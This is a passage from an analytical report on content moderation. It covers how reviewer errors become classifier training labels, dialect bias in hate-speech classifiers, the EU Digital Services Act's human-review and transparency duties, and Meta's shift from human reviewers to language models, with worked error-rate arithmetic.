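In November 2023, Meta (2023) declared the first recommendation complete. It had set up a working group to standardize how its teams manage banks, although the group was still developing the rules for rechecking heavily appealed images.

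The second took until the second half of 2025. Meta now pauses enforcement against a banked image when it gets many matches, and if nobody reviews the image within a target time, the pause becomes permanent. Delay, which kept a harmless picture banned in 2022, now lets such an image circulate, even a hateful one. The pause doesn't depend on appeals, so it could catch a mistake that appeal reviewers would repeat, but not one affecting an image that only a small community shares. Meta gave the Board the details in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how often the procedure works.

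### How a verdict becomes a training label

A reviewer's mistake also spreads through the classifier, but more slowly. Meta (2023) says it uses data on removals and restorations to develop its classifiers. A reviewer's verdict on a post becomes a label, the classifier learns to predict such labels, and its next flags go back to the same reviewers. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) warns that automation amplifies human error in this way, through biases in the training data.

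Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 41% of posts like the one about the tram, as in the earlier example. A classifier trained on their verdicts learns to predict reviewers' decisions, which don't always follow the rule. If it could recognize these posts perfectly, it would score them at about 0.41, because 41% of them are labeled "hate speech". A classifier trained on accurate labels would score them near zero. On a platform that sends every post scoring above 0.3 to review, the first classifier would flag all of these posts and the second none.

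A mistaken label is harder to undo than a mistaken image in a bank, which someone can delete in a moment. The label's influence is spread across the whole model, so the platform has to find the bad labels, correct them and retrain the classifier.

Whether the error grows with each round of training depends on how far reviewers follow the classifier. Let *a* be the share of these posts that reviewers would wrongly remove if the classifier had no influence on them, *s* its current score for such posts and *b* the strength of its influence. Then

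share wrongly removed = *a* + *b* · *s*

Each retraining sets *s* to the share removed in the previous round, and over many rounds the share approaches *a* / (1 − *b*). If *a* is 35% and the classifier has no influence (*b* = 0), the share stays at 35%. If *b* is 0.2, it rises to about 44%. If *b* is 0.5, it rises to 52.5% in the second round, 61% in the third and eventually 70%. Reviewers who would have cleared most of these posts without the classifier's influence then remove most of them. The experiments described earlier don't provide a value of *b* for professional moderators, though the Snapchat results suggest that it may be small. Even with no influence, the classifier keeps sending reviewers the posts they misjudge.

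### Labels that depended on dialect

The best-known early evidence that classifiers learn their annotators' errors concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets reproduced the pattern. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports in a review of this research that the classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American.

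Unequal rates alone don't prove that the labels were wrong, since the tweets might have differed. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, which found that annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The wording of the tweets can't explain that difference, so it must have come from what the annotators knew.

The experiment shows that some of the bias arose when people labelled the tweets, before any classifier processed them, and that a little context reduced it. It doesn't show that every changed label was an improvement, because annotators who know the dialect might excuse a real insult. "Offensive" is also a broader category than hate speech.

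Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same bias in all five. In another study, in 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Correcting the classifier afterwards is possible but unreliable. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, a report written in 2020, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) found that the success of such corrections depended heavily on how researchers had assembled the training data.

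### Do current classifiers still do this?

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These are ratios of average scores, so they don't show how many more posts a platform would flag. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.0088 is 8.8-fold, but both scores fall below any sensible threshold. Ghimire also argues that biased scores do harm through the threshold people choose.

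Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran the broadest test of commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They sent more than five million queries to five services, one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon and two from Google. The services frequently relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs (insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves) and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that avoided explicit words. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

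One would expect both kinds of error from classifiers that depend too much on vocabulary. The audit's results don't translate directly into error rates on Facebook or YouTube today, because large platforms have their own classifiers and the audit gives model dates for only two of the services, both from 2023.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five newer open systems, including two current multilingual guard models, which are language models trained to screen text for harm. The tests used hateful sentences in 11 languages and harmless ones that resemble them, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", which contains a word also used as an insult. In 2021, four models tested on an English suite with such examples classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this difference to training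 data that contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

The researchers calculated how often each system gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless lookalike, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The systems were reliably less accurate than an individual native speaker on the same sentences in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for a vendor, Tuteliq, but the test sentences are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

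They also found that when only false positives are counted, the language a classifier handles worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly. A classifier that barely recognizes hate speech in a language may flag very little in it, harmless or not, so a low false-positive rate doesn't prove that it works well in that language.

Language models may also acquire a dialect bias from reward models, which score their answers during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average when the text was in African American Language. The study did not test moderation, but its finding matters if platforms hand moderation to language models.

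All of these tests concern software alone, so they indicate which harmless posts reach the queue but not how many of those posts reviewers clear. The 2019 experiment gives some reason for hope about dialect, because people who knew the dialect judged differently. A platform could tell reviewers about the dialect or send such posts to reviewers who speak it.

### Posts that nobody labels

Reviewers mostly see posts that a classifier or a user has flagged, so new labels come mainly from posts that already look suspicious.

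Suppose 100,000 posts on a platform mention an ethnic group, and 100 of them are hateful. The classifier flags 200 of these posts, of which 80 are hateful and 120 harmless. Even if reviewers judge all 200 correctly, 40% of the posts they label are hateful, compared with 0.1% of all posts that mention the group. A classifier trained only on these labels could easily learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate.

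Researchers at the University of Southern California gave a similar explanation in 2020 for classifiers that were oversensitive to words such as "gay" and "black". The training data came from places with unusually high rates of hate speech, such as white supremacist forums. According to the university's engineering school, the researchers built a classifier that gave more weight to the words around a group's name. On 12,500 New York Times articles, which contained no hate speech except in quotations, accuracy rose from 77% to 90%.

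When a reviewer corrects a wrong flag, the classifier gets a very useful label, because the post is a harmless example that resembles hate speech. But reviewers are most likely to misjudge these same posts, so their labels are also among the least reliable.

When software removes a post that no reviewer has read, the post gets a human label only if its author appeals. Appeals could supply many of the missing examples. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate-speech removals, according to the Oversight Board. Eight in ten of the people appealing used a new option to add context, and one in five of those said they had meant to raise awareness, which comes to about 1.1 million appeals. Some of these people had surely posted hate speech, but experts who labelled even a small sample would find a good deal of counterspeech.

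A more general remedy is to label some unflagged posts too. In the example, the platform could draw 200 at random from the 99,800 unflagged posts and count each 499 times in training, because it stands for 499 posts. The hateful share among posts that name the group would then fall from 40% to about 0.1%, close to the true share. The sample would probably include none of the 20 hateful posts that the classifier missed, so this method does more to prevent wrong flags than to find missed hate speech.

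Meta also says it is shifting from automated detection towards user reports across the company. Users will then select more of the posts for review, but they have biases too, as on the neighbourhood network mentioned earlier.

### Estimating reviewers' errors from their disagreements

A platform that trains on reviewers' verdicts has reason to measure how often they are wrong, and Facebook built a statistical system, CLARA (2020), to do this. Makhijani and colleagues write that it uses reviewers' decisions to estimate how much content breaks the rules and the reviewers' confusion matrix, a table of how often they judge violating and harmless posts correctly. In the notation used for the Twitter queue, the first estimate is *p* and the second gives *t* and *f*.

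It may seem impossible to estimate error rates without knowing the right answers, but a simplified version shows how disagreement can reveal them. Three equally accurate reviewers judge every post separately, and the platform counts how many posts receive three, two, one or no votes for removal. The expected share with three votes is

*p* · *t*³ + (1 − *p*) · *f*³

and similar formulas give the other shares. The four shares add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers, enough to work out the three unknowns if reviewers are better than chance. CLARA also uses machine learning, and is more sophisticated than this.

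The simple method assumes that reviewers err independently of one another, both on hateful posts and on posts that aren't hateful. Suppose a queue of 1,000 posts contains 500 hateful ones, 400 plainly harmless ones and 100 misleading ones, such as quotations of slurs. Each reviewer votes to remove 90% of the hateful posts, 1% of the plainly harmless ones and 90% of the misleading ones.

| | True value | Estimate from the votes |
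|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 600 |
| Hateful posts confirmed (*t*) | 90% | 90% |
| Reviewer false-positive rate (*f*) | 18.8% | 1% |

The misleading posts get as many votes as the hateful ones, so the method counts them as hateful. Adding more reviewers who make the same mistakes wouldn't help, because both kinds of post would still get the same votes. Shared errors that inflate a classifier's accuracy score, as in the MIT experiment, can therefore make the reviewers look better too.

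The classifier can't settle the matter if it was trained on the same reviewers' verdicts. *Confident learning*, a common way to find bad labels, trains a model on the labels and picks out the ones that disagree with its predictions. This works when mistakes are rare and scattered. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which the errors were frequent and systematic. The model learned the errors and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence, so people had to recheck the documents to find the error rate. That collection has nothing to do with hate speech, but a classifier would have the same problem if it were trained on the verdicts of reviewers who consistently mistake quotation for attack.

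Methods such as CLARA still help detect careless reviewers and give more weight to reliable ones. Detecting shared errors takes a blind audit like those described earlier, and the sample should include posts on which all reviewers agreed. In the example, all three reviewers would vote to remove about 437 posts, of which about 73 are harmless, whereas a false-positive rate of 1% would predict almost none.

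## The EU Digital Services Act: human review as a legal duty

The *Digital Services Act* of the European Parliament and Council (2022), or DSA, limits companies' usual freedom to keep the results of reviewer audits private. It requires platforms to explain removals, involve people in decisions on complaints and publish error rates for their automated tools. The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

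### What the law requires

| Article | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools, and the number of complaints and reversals |
| 17 | Give the user reasons for a removal, including any use of automation to detect the post or decide on it |
| 20 | Offer a free complaints procedure for at least six months, with decisions that are not solely automated |
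| 21 | Engage in good faith with certified outside dispute bodies, whose decisions are not binding |
| 42 | If it is very large, publish accuracy figures and moderator numbers by official EU language, and describe moderators' qualifications and training |

None of these articles requires a person to check a flag before the platform acts on it. Software may remove the post about the tram without anyone reading it, as long as the platform gives the writer its reasons and considers any complaint she makes. The platform must involve a person only if she complains, and many people never do.

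Article 15 covers the errors of automated tools, but it also leaves out how often reviewers confirm a wrong flag, the figure that matters most for wrongful removals after review. In its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its software and its reviewers, but it gives accuracy figures only for automation.

### Would a few seconds of review be enough?

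Suppose a reviewer opens the woman's complaint, sees the insult and rejects it after three seconds. Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from leaving those decisions entirely to software. On a literal reading, this platform may have complied, because a person made the decision and a qualified manager supervises the team.

The rest of Article 20 makes that reading hard to defend. Platforms must handle complaints diligently and not arbitrarily, and send the user a reasoned answer. They must also reverse a decision when the complaint gives sufficient grounds, which a reviewer can't judge without reading the complaint.

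A fast review doesn't by itself break the law, since a reviewer can clear a simple case, such as a comment about black and white chess pieces, in three seconds. A regulator would learn more from checking whether the reviewer saw the user's explanation, had time to read the whole post and was free to reverse the decision than from timing the review. In the wampum belt case, which predates these rules, Meta hid from the second reviewer that the artist had complained. Hiding a user's explanation from everyone who decides the complaint would be difficult to reconcile with Article 20.

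In 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, reached a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission was concerned that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence. The finding is not a ruling, and Meta can respond to it.

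### What courts have said about token reviewers

Most of the legal guidance on nominal human involvement comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. European data-protection authorities have said that a company can't avoid this restriction through token human involvement. They say the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant information.

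In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. A bank makes the final decision on a loan, but the Court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered cases in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

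By analogy, a classifier's flag could count as the real decision if reviewers almost always confirm it. But a high confirmation rate doesn't prove that the review is a formality. In a queue of 950 hateful and 50 harmless flagged posts, a careful reviewer might remove 940 of the hateful posts and 10 of the harmless ones. A careless reviewer might clear 50 posts at random and remove the rest. Both confirm 95% of the flags, but the first wrongly removes 20% of the harmless posts and the second about 95%. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to test reviewers on posts whose correct labels are already known.

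The analogy is also limited because the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when EU law authorizes them and provides suitable safeguards, and the DSA arguably does both for moderation. The court rulings therefore support a demanding interpretation of the complaints procedure, but they don't create a right to have a person check every removal.

### What users learn about automation

A user can contest a machine's mistake more effectively if she knows a machine was involved. The European Commission keeps a public database of the reasons platforms give for their decisions. In one entry, *Statement of reason details*, TikTok explains a decision it made under its misinformation rules about a video posted in May 2026. It says it detected the violation "using automated measures" and enforces its rules through a mix of technology and human moderation. This satisfies much of the wording of Article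 17, but the user can't tell from a general reference to human moderation how much attention anyone gave her video.

The database is also unreliable on this point. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million entries from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked almost every entry as non-automated, which the researchers consider implausible because it had usually acted on the day the content appeared. X's claim that people were involved in 99.75% of hate-speech removals comes from a different report, but these entries are a reason to treat it cautiously.

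Even simple counts do not match. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database held only about 170,000 of them. The European Commission says that the standard format introduced for these reports makes it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms, but this gap suggests first checking whether the platforms counted the same things.

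### Error rates in the standardized reports

The first reports in the new format appeared in early 2026. They give the accuracy, precision and recall of each platform's automated tools for all violations together. Accuracy here is the share of the software's decisions, including decisions not to act, that were right.

It is possible to work out what kind of content each platform must have tested. If *b* is the share of tested items that broke the rules, the software's mistakes consist of the violations it missed and the harmless items it wrongly flagged. Adding the two and solving for *b* gives

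*b* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall · (1 − precision) / precision)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures collected by Trujillo and colleagues.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
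| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

If each platform calculated its three figures from a single set of items, Facebook tested its software on content that was nearly all harmless, while nearly all of TikTok's test content broke the rules. Software that never flagged anything would then have been right at least 99% of the time on Facebook's set, so Facebook's accuracy is unremarkable. On the same assumption, TikTok's software must have wrongly flagged more than 40% of the few harmless items in its set, despite a precision of 97.6%.

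Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because with that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%. The company may have averaged results from several systems or countries. YouTube's recall implies that its software missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations, but YouTube says its classifiers first detected most of the videos it removes. The recall figure probably measures something narrower.

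Reported accuracy depends heavily on how it is defined. TikTok reported 99.2% for the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) and 91.8% for the second half, in the new format. The drop is far more likely to reflect a change in what TikTok counted than a tenfold rise in its error rate within six months.

### What counts as an error?

Platforms also differ in what they treat as a mistake, and Meta uses more than one measure itself.

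| Measure | What counts as an error | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's overturn rate in the EU, 4.1% | An automated action that Meta later reversed | All automated actions |
| Meta's worldwide figure, under 0.1% | An incorrect removal | All content that people produced |
| TikTok's precision, 97.6% | An automated decision not confirmed as correct | Automated decisions |

The overturn rate covers Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, before the new format. Like YouTube's overturn rate, it omits errors the platform never reversed, and Meta calls it an approximate indicator. Facebook's precision of 96% in the new format implies an error rate of 4%, similar to the overturn rate, so either Meta corrects most of its errors or it still bases its precision figure partly on reversals.

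The worldwide figure sounds much better because it counts mistakes as a share of all content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. For 200 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. Meta also said that it removed less than 1% of all content for violating its policies. If both figures were close to those limits, about one removal in ten would have been wrong.

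Social Media Today reports that TikTok defines precision as the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct". If the people checking those decisions knew what the software had decided, TikTok's precision figure could be too high for the same reason that the language models' scores were in the MIT experiment.

### Hate speech disappears in the average

Overall precision is almost useless for judging how accurately software removes hate speech. Hateful conduct accounted for only 2.3% of Facebook's automated removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, while spam made up 56%. If Facebook's software had been right about 60% of its hateful-conduct removals and 97% of all others, its overall precision would still have been about 96%.

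Facebook's earlier report gives more detail, but no error rate for hate speech alone. Besides removing posts, Facebook reduced the reach of 48,115 posts as possible hateful conduct, all but 26 of them automatically. It reversed about 46 of these demotions for every 100 complaints, compared with about 12 for removals, only half of which were automated. Automation may not be the only reason for the difference, because Meta demotes posts that don't necessarily break its rules and may be more willing to reverse a demotion than a removal.

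Article 42 requires a breakdown by language, which is more informative than the average. On Facebook, the overturn rate for automated action against ordinary posts ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. Every language had a higher rate than the 4.1% Meta published for Facebook and Instagram combined, presumably because the combined figure includes other kinds of action or content without an identifiable language.

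Meta reported one Maltese-speaking reviewer for the two platforms, three for Estonian and none for Irish. The shortage of Maltese speakers does not clearly explain the high overturn rate for Maltese, since Estonian had a rate of only 6.4% and Italian had 343 reviewers. A low rate can also mean that few people recognized the mistakes. The figures are most useful for choosing which languages to audit.

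The law requires very large platforms to publish moderator numbers but sets no minimum. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in its latest report, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today (2026). It removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. A person was involved in the other 6 million or so removals, but the published summary doesn't include the number for hate speech.

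### Outside dispute bodies

Users who disagree with a platform's decision can take the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff judge whether the decision followed the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results for April 2025 to March 2026.

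| Hate-speech disputes in which the Centre saw the content | Cases | Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform had removed the post | 77 | 35 (45%) |
| Platform had left the post up | 1,433 | 1,006 (70%) |

The 70% figure covers posts that the Centre thought the platforms should have removed, so it is not evidence of wrongful removal. Only the first row is relevant to that question. With 77 cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, even before allowing for users choosing which cases to bring.

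Still, people who looked again at posts that platforms had judged to be hate speech disagreed 45% of the time. That is far above the share of hateful-conduct complaints that led Facebook to restore a post, though the comparison is loose. The Centre's cases come from several platforms and probably from unusually determined users, and the Centre may interpret the rules differently.

In a dispute from Romania, TikTok had suspended a user's account for hate speech. The Centre examined the post that had led to the suspension and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike against the account, and TikTok told the Centre that it had done so.

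The larger number of disputes about posts left up reflects who uses the procedure. Three organizations that work against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre reviewed content left online. One of them, digiQ in Slovakia, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Such organizations look for posts that seem to break the rules and submit them, while a person whose post was wrongly removed may not know that dispute bodies exist. The totals therefore can't show whether a platform more often leaves up posts that break its rules or removes posts that don't.

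The Centre also decided 7,378 disputes in the user's favour without seeing the content, because the platform had not supplied it. Users won 88% of all cases when these default decisions are counted, but only 59% of those in which the Centre reviewed the content.

A decision in the user's favour may change nothing, because the platform can reject it. Facebook received 491 decisions from dispute bodies in the first half of 2025, and 295 went against it. Meta said it implemented the decision in 32% of disputes. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute, so a restored post may already have lost most of its audience.

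### Does a duty of human oversight protect bad systems?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and often can't tell the two apart. The policies still make a faulty algorithm look safe, so a government can adopt it and blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

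Green's argument applies partly to moderation. A platform can point to its reviewers when critics complain about its classifier, although those reviewers may decide in 18 seconds and misread the same slur the classifier did. The experiments on explanations and proposed labels support Green's doubts that people can catch a machine's mistakes. But Green wrote about governments, which can often decline to use an algorithm. A platform with billions of posts can't check them all by hand, so its realistic choice is automation with or without human review.

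Defenders of human review can reply that people correct errors when they have time, relevant information and the authority to disagree. Reviewers restored the Colombian cartoon in 210 of 215 appeals. The Commission's impact assessment for the DSA cited the pandemic, when platforms relied more on automation and wrongful removals and appeals increased. Neither example isolates the effect of time or authority, and a second reviewer can repeat the first one's mistake, as happened with the wampum belt post. Still, both examples are evidence against the claim that human oversight is generally useless.

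Meta could also spend more time on each complaint without adding many reviewers. At 18 seconds each, the 197,216 complaints about hateful-conduct removals on Facebook in the EU would take about 986 hours to review. At five minutes each, they would take about 16,400 hours, roughly the work of 16 full-time reviewers over six months. Covering every language and allowing for breaks and training would require more people, but still few compared with the 635 German-speaking reviewers Meta reported for Facebook and Instagram.

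Green's criticism is therefore strongest for the quick check before a removal. The reply to it is strongest for complaints, where there are fewer posts to review and the author can explain what the reviewer missed. The DSA sensibly requires human involvement at the complaint stage, but this doesn't help people who don't complain.

Green proposes requiring governments to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit the evidence to public scrutiny. The equivalent for moderation would be for platforms to publish reviewers' false-positive rates from blind audits, with separate rates for first reviews and complaints, and for quotation and counterspeech. The DSA already requires platforms to measure their software's accuracy. Extending that duty to reviewers would show whether they catch the software's mistakes or merely approve them.

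## Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models

Since 2025, Meta has given a growing share of its reviewers' work to large language models, which it says make fewer mistakes than people. A model that processes every post in full could avoid the careless mistakes behind many wrongful removals. It could also repeat the errors that reviewers share, especially if it was trained on their decisions.

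### Fewer automated removals

The change began on 7 January 2025, when Meta announced that it would allow more speech. Its software would keep searching for illegal content and the most serious violations, but the company would rely more on user reports for less serious ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

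By the end of March, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a later reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis. But a platform can halve its mistakes without becoming more accurate. If 1,500 of 10,000 removals are wrongful and the platform removes half as much of everything, wrongful removals fall to 750 but precision stays at 85%. Precision would rise to 92% if the platform instead avoided 750 wrongful removals and kept all the correct ones.

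Meta probably reduced wrongful removals both by looking for fewer violations and by judging them more accurately. SMEX, a digital-rights group, points out that a platform that looks for fewer violations will make fewer wrongful removals, and Meta did report acting on less content. Precision may also have improved. Meta first published a worldwide figure for the third quarter of 2025, reporting that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. That is near the better end of the December estimate, but the new figure may include the spam attacks that the old one left out. Neither figure is broken down by rule, so the precision of hate-speech removals could be much lower.

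### A model's second opinion

The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* reports that, according to Meta, language models now also provide a second opinion, mainly on posts already flagged for removal, including possible hate speech. The models work alongside the existing classifiers.

If a post comes down only when both the reviewer and the model flag it as hate speech, the model can keep harmless posts up but can't cause new removals. It has the same effect as the second reviewer in the Twitter estimates, who cut wrongful removals from 153 to 8 when the two reviewers made unrelated errors. If an equally accurate model became the only reviewer, wrongful removals would return to 153.

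A language model doesn't skim when the queue is long, as a person might, so it would have read the statement of purpose at the end of the wampum belt post. But running the same model on a post twice adds little, because it will usually make the same mistake again. Two human reviewers sometimes disagree, which shows the platform that a post is difficult. Language models also aren't precise by default, as GPT-5.1 showed when it wrongly flagged many posts in the Twitter audit.

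In early 2025 Meta was also using models to take posts out of review queues when the models classified them, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. This saves a lot of reviewing but may do little for the harmless posts most likely to be wrongly removed. If a queue holds 500 harmless posts, 400 of them plainly harmless and 100 misleading, like the post about the tram, and reviewers wrongly remove 1% of the plain ones and 41% of the misleading ones, as in the earlier example, there are 45 wrongful removals. If the models clear all 400 plain posts, 41 wrongful removals remain.

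### What a model learns from reviewers' verdicts

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta's moderation models had learned from reviewers' past decisions. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says these included decisions on appeals. Appeal decisions are probably better labels than first decisions, because at least two people have considered the post. But the artist who made the wampum belt lost the appeal, and a model trained on that decision would have learned that the post was hate speech.

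A classifier trained on reviewers' verdicts reproduces their errors, as the Colombian case showed. If it must give a single answer, it can also make some of those errors more frequent. If reviewers wrongly remove 60% of one kind of harmless post and 41% of another, a model that recognizes both kinds and gives the most likely verdict will remove every post of the first kind and none of the second. Because it repeats the majority's mistakes every time and drops the minority's, a model could make fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall and still wrongly remove more counterspeech.

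Meta also trained its models on its written rules, so a model might apply the allowance for quoting hateful words where hurried reviewers did not. Only a test on posts that quote such words could show whether the rules or the reviewers' decisions influence the models more.

### The 2026 rollout and the 13% figure

In March 2026 Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these vendors include Accenture and that the new tools use large language models. Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten existing systems in all its tests.

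The early results Meta published cover scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech. For solicitation, the models caught more than twice as much violating content as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

By June, according to the Financial Times, language models had taken over about half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates this change to 2025, but Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, based on the same article, dates it to 2026. Meta aimed to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. People familiar with the plan expected it to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that saving money was the purpose and cited quality. It said that in preliminary tests since March, language models had made 13%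 fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations.

These two numbers are consistent with quite different outcomes for harmless posts. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 posts, half of which break the rules, reviewers catch 4,000 violations and wrongly remove 500 harmless posts. The model catches 10% more violations, or 4,400. The number of harmless posts it removes depends on what Meta counted as a mistake.

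| Meaning of "mistakes" | Reviewers | Model | Harmless posts the model removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 500 | 435 | 435 |
| Share of removals that are wrongful | 11.1% | 9.7% | 471 |
| All wrong decisions, including missed violations | 1,500 | 1,305 | 705 |

Under the last interpretation, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes because it misses far fewer violations, but wrongful removals rise by 41%. Meta has not said which interpretation is right.

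Even on the most favourable reading, replacing reviewers with a model would be a modest improvement for a queue in which most posts are harmless. In the Twitter queue, reducing the reviewer false-positive rate by 13% would lower wrongful removals from 153 to 133. Keeping the reviewer and adding an equally accurate model would lower them to about 51, even if their errors were moderately correlated (0.3), but more hate speech would stay up.

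The ground truth Meta used to evaluate the model is also unknown. If it was the verdicts of Meta's most experienced reviewers, any error the model shares with them would count as a correct answer. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it now also uses AI to help measure how much content breaks its rules. If a language model labels the samples for that measurement and people don't independently check the labels, the model's errors could distort the measurement too.

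An average can hide a decline in accuracy in some languages. If 70% of the reviewers' mistakes were in English, a model that made 25% fewer mistakes in English and 15% more in other languages would still make 13% fewer overall. Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but those figures don't measure accuracy. The company also hasn't separated its results for hate speech from those for other rules. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible reduction in false positives but urged Meta to publish test results across different cultures and conflict zones.

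### What employees and outside monitors report

Some of Meta's employees describe a much less careful transition. One insider quoted by the Financial Times said the models still removed harmless content or made it less visible, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, a claim the company disputes.

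In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds. They said the automated systems misunderstood context, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts. Users then found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026).

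These accounts don't necessarily contradict Meta's figures. Employees who handle complaints and failures see many errors but not the correct decisions needed to calculate an error rate. The company's tests may give a good average while missing the languages and kinds of posts that worry its staff. A model with a 13% lower error rate would also make 74% more mistakes if it judged twice as many posts.

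Meta's reports also give some support to the employees' argument that software spreads mistakes faster. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, which one tired reviewer could not have done. Meta doesn't identify the system responsible, so the bug isn't evidence against language models in particular.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025. Many news reports compare this with 657 in the first half of 2026, but Infobae reports that 514 of those 657 incidents, which spanned 44 countries, were on Meta's platforms. On those numbers, the monthly average for Meta rose from about 18 to 86.

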